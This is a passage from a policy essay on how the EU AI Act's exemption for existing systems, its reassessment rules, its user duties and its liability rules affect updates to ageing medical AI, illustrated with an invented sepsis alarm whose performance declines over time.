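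If a fixed deadline means the supplier has to pay for the assessment by 2030 anyway, retraining at the same time adds only €50,000 to its costs and is worthwhile again. The problem therefore comes more from tying the assessment to the update than from the cost of the assessment.

The cut-off in Article 111 gives a supplier a reason to sell at least one unit before August 2028, even if the product would benefit from more testing. But it also gives the supplier a reason to finish overdue updates before that date, which could reduce technical debt in the short term.

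How strongly these incentives affect suppliers is uncertain. Good evidence would include company records of updates that engineers prepared and managers cancelled because of the cost of reassessment. Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, so the continued use of the original does not show that these incentives deterred an update.

Reviewing changes is still useful because updates can introduce faults. The Patriot's clock error became dangerous after an incomplete software improvement, and a retrained model can fail on patients whom the old one handled well. Letting suppliers update without review would remove the incentive to leave systems alone, but faulty updates would be more likely to enter service.

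### Advance approval, duties on users, and liability

Advance approval addresses this problem most directly. A supplier with an authorized plan can retrain its model without a full review each time. In the EU, changes that the supplier planned in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The exception in Article 43 refers specifically to systems that continue to learn in use, but the general definition also excludes planned changes.

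A plan permits updates but does not necessarily require them, so a supplier could hold one for eight years and never retrain. It also does not automatically help older products. In the United States, the FDA reviews a plan as part of a marketing submission, so the maker of an old device without a plan has to apply first. Schnurr notes that suppliers can also choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. If they define it narrowly, they will soon need another review, but if they define it very broadly, they could make changes that nobody has examined closely.

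Even a carefully planned update to one hospital system can cause problems in another. In an example from Schnurr, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward afterwards. If the first supplier recalibrates its system under an approved plan, and it then labels 15% of patients high-risk instead of 20%, the ward system will monitor some patients less closely, although neither their condition nor the ward system has changed. Both suppliers may have followed the rules without anyone testing the two systems together.

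Duties on users could cover changes that suppliers cannot see. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk systems to monitor them according to the supplier's instructions and to ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to believe that a system presents a risk, they must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use.

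These duties will start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. They have a large gap for old systems, because Article 111 exempts "operators", which the Act defines to include users as well as suppliers. A hospital with an unchanged alarm from 2026 would therefore have no duty under Article 26 to monitor it, unless the 2030 deadline applied.

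Even where the duties apply, they may not reveal slow ageing. Users must keep a system's logs for at least six months. Over six months, the alarm in the example would lose only 1.25 percentage points of sensitivity, while chance alone could shift the sensitivity measured in 250 cases by about 5 points in either direction. A hospital that kept only six months of logs could miss a decline that would be obvious from several years of records.

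An injured patient can sue over an old alarm as well as a new one, even if the system has not been changed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, and a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update if supplying it was within its control. But the directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the alarm sold in August would fall under the older rules. The directive also generally sets a ten-year limit on claims, and a substantial modification starts a new period, so a supplier that leaves its product unchanged gets closer to the end of its liability each year.

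Patients may also find it hard to prove that neglect harmed them. By the eighth year, the alarm misses 40 of every 100 sepsis cases, but it would have missed 20 of the 100 when new. If the 40 include those same 20, there is a 50% chance that neglect caused any particular miss. In the fourth year, when the alarm misses 30 cases, the chance is 33%. A US civil court usually asks whether neglect was more likely than not the cause, so a patient relying on these figures alone would lose in both years. The patient would also have to show that an earlier alert would have led to better treatment.

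Liability can discourage monitoring, because a hospital that measures a decline in an AI system's performance and does nothing creates evidence against itself. A court could also find a hospital negligent for never checking, but that risk is a weaker incentive if hospitals believe nobody will notice.

### The case for exempting old systems

Recital 177 cites legal certainty, time to adapt, and continuity of use as reasons for exempting existing systems. Suppliers designed these systems under other rules and may no longer have the training data or documentation that a new assessment would require. Most of the standards are unfinished, so suppliers would also struggle to know exactly what to prepare.

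The cost of compulsory reassessment would fall most heavily on products with few customers. A €300,000 assessment comes to €1,000 per hospital for an alarm used in 300 hospitals, but €100,000 per hospital for a specialist tool used in three. A supplier might withdraw the specialist tool even if it still worked well, and a children's hospital might have nothing to replace it with. Reassessing such tools could therefore do more harm than the problems with ageing systems it was meant to prevent.

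In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU's demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the 2026 amendments only postponed the problem. If that is right, extending the same demands to every old system would subject more systems to excessive requirements. But a supplier's difficulty in meeting all the requirements is a weak reason to exempt a hospital from checking whether its alarm still works.

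The law could require that check separately from the full assessment. For example, hospitals could be required to review 200 recent sepsis cases a year and count how many the alarm caught. This would estimate sensitivity to within about 6 percentage points, probably enough to reveal the decline in the invented alarm by its third or fourth year. The hospital would then know it needed to act, although it might still depend on the supplier for a repair.
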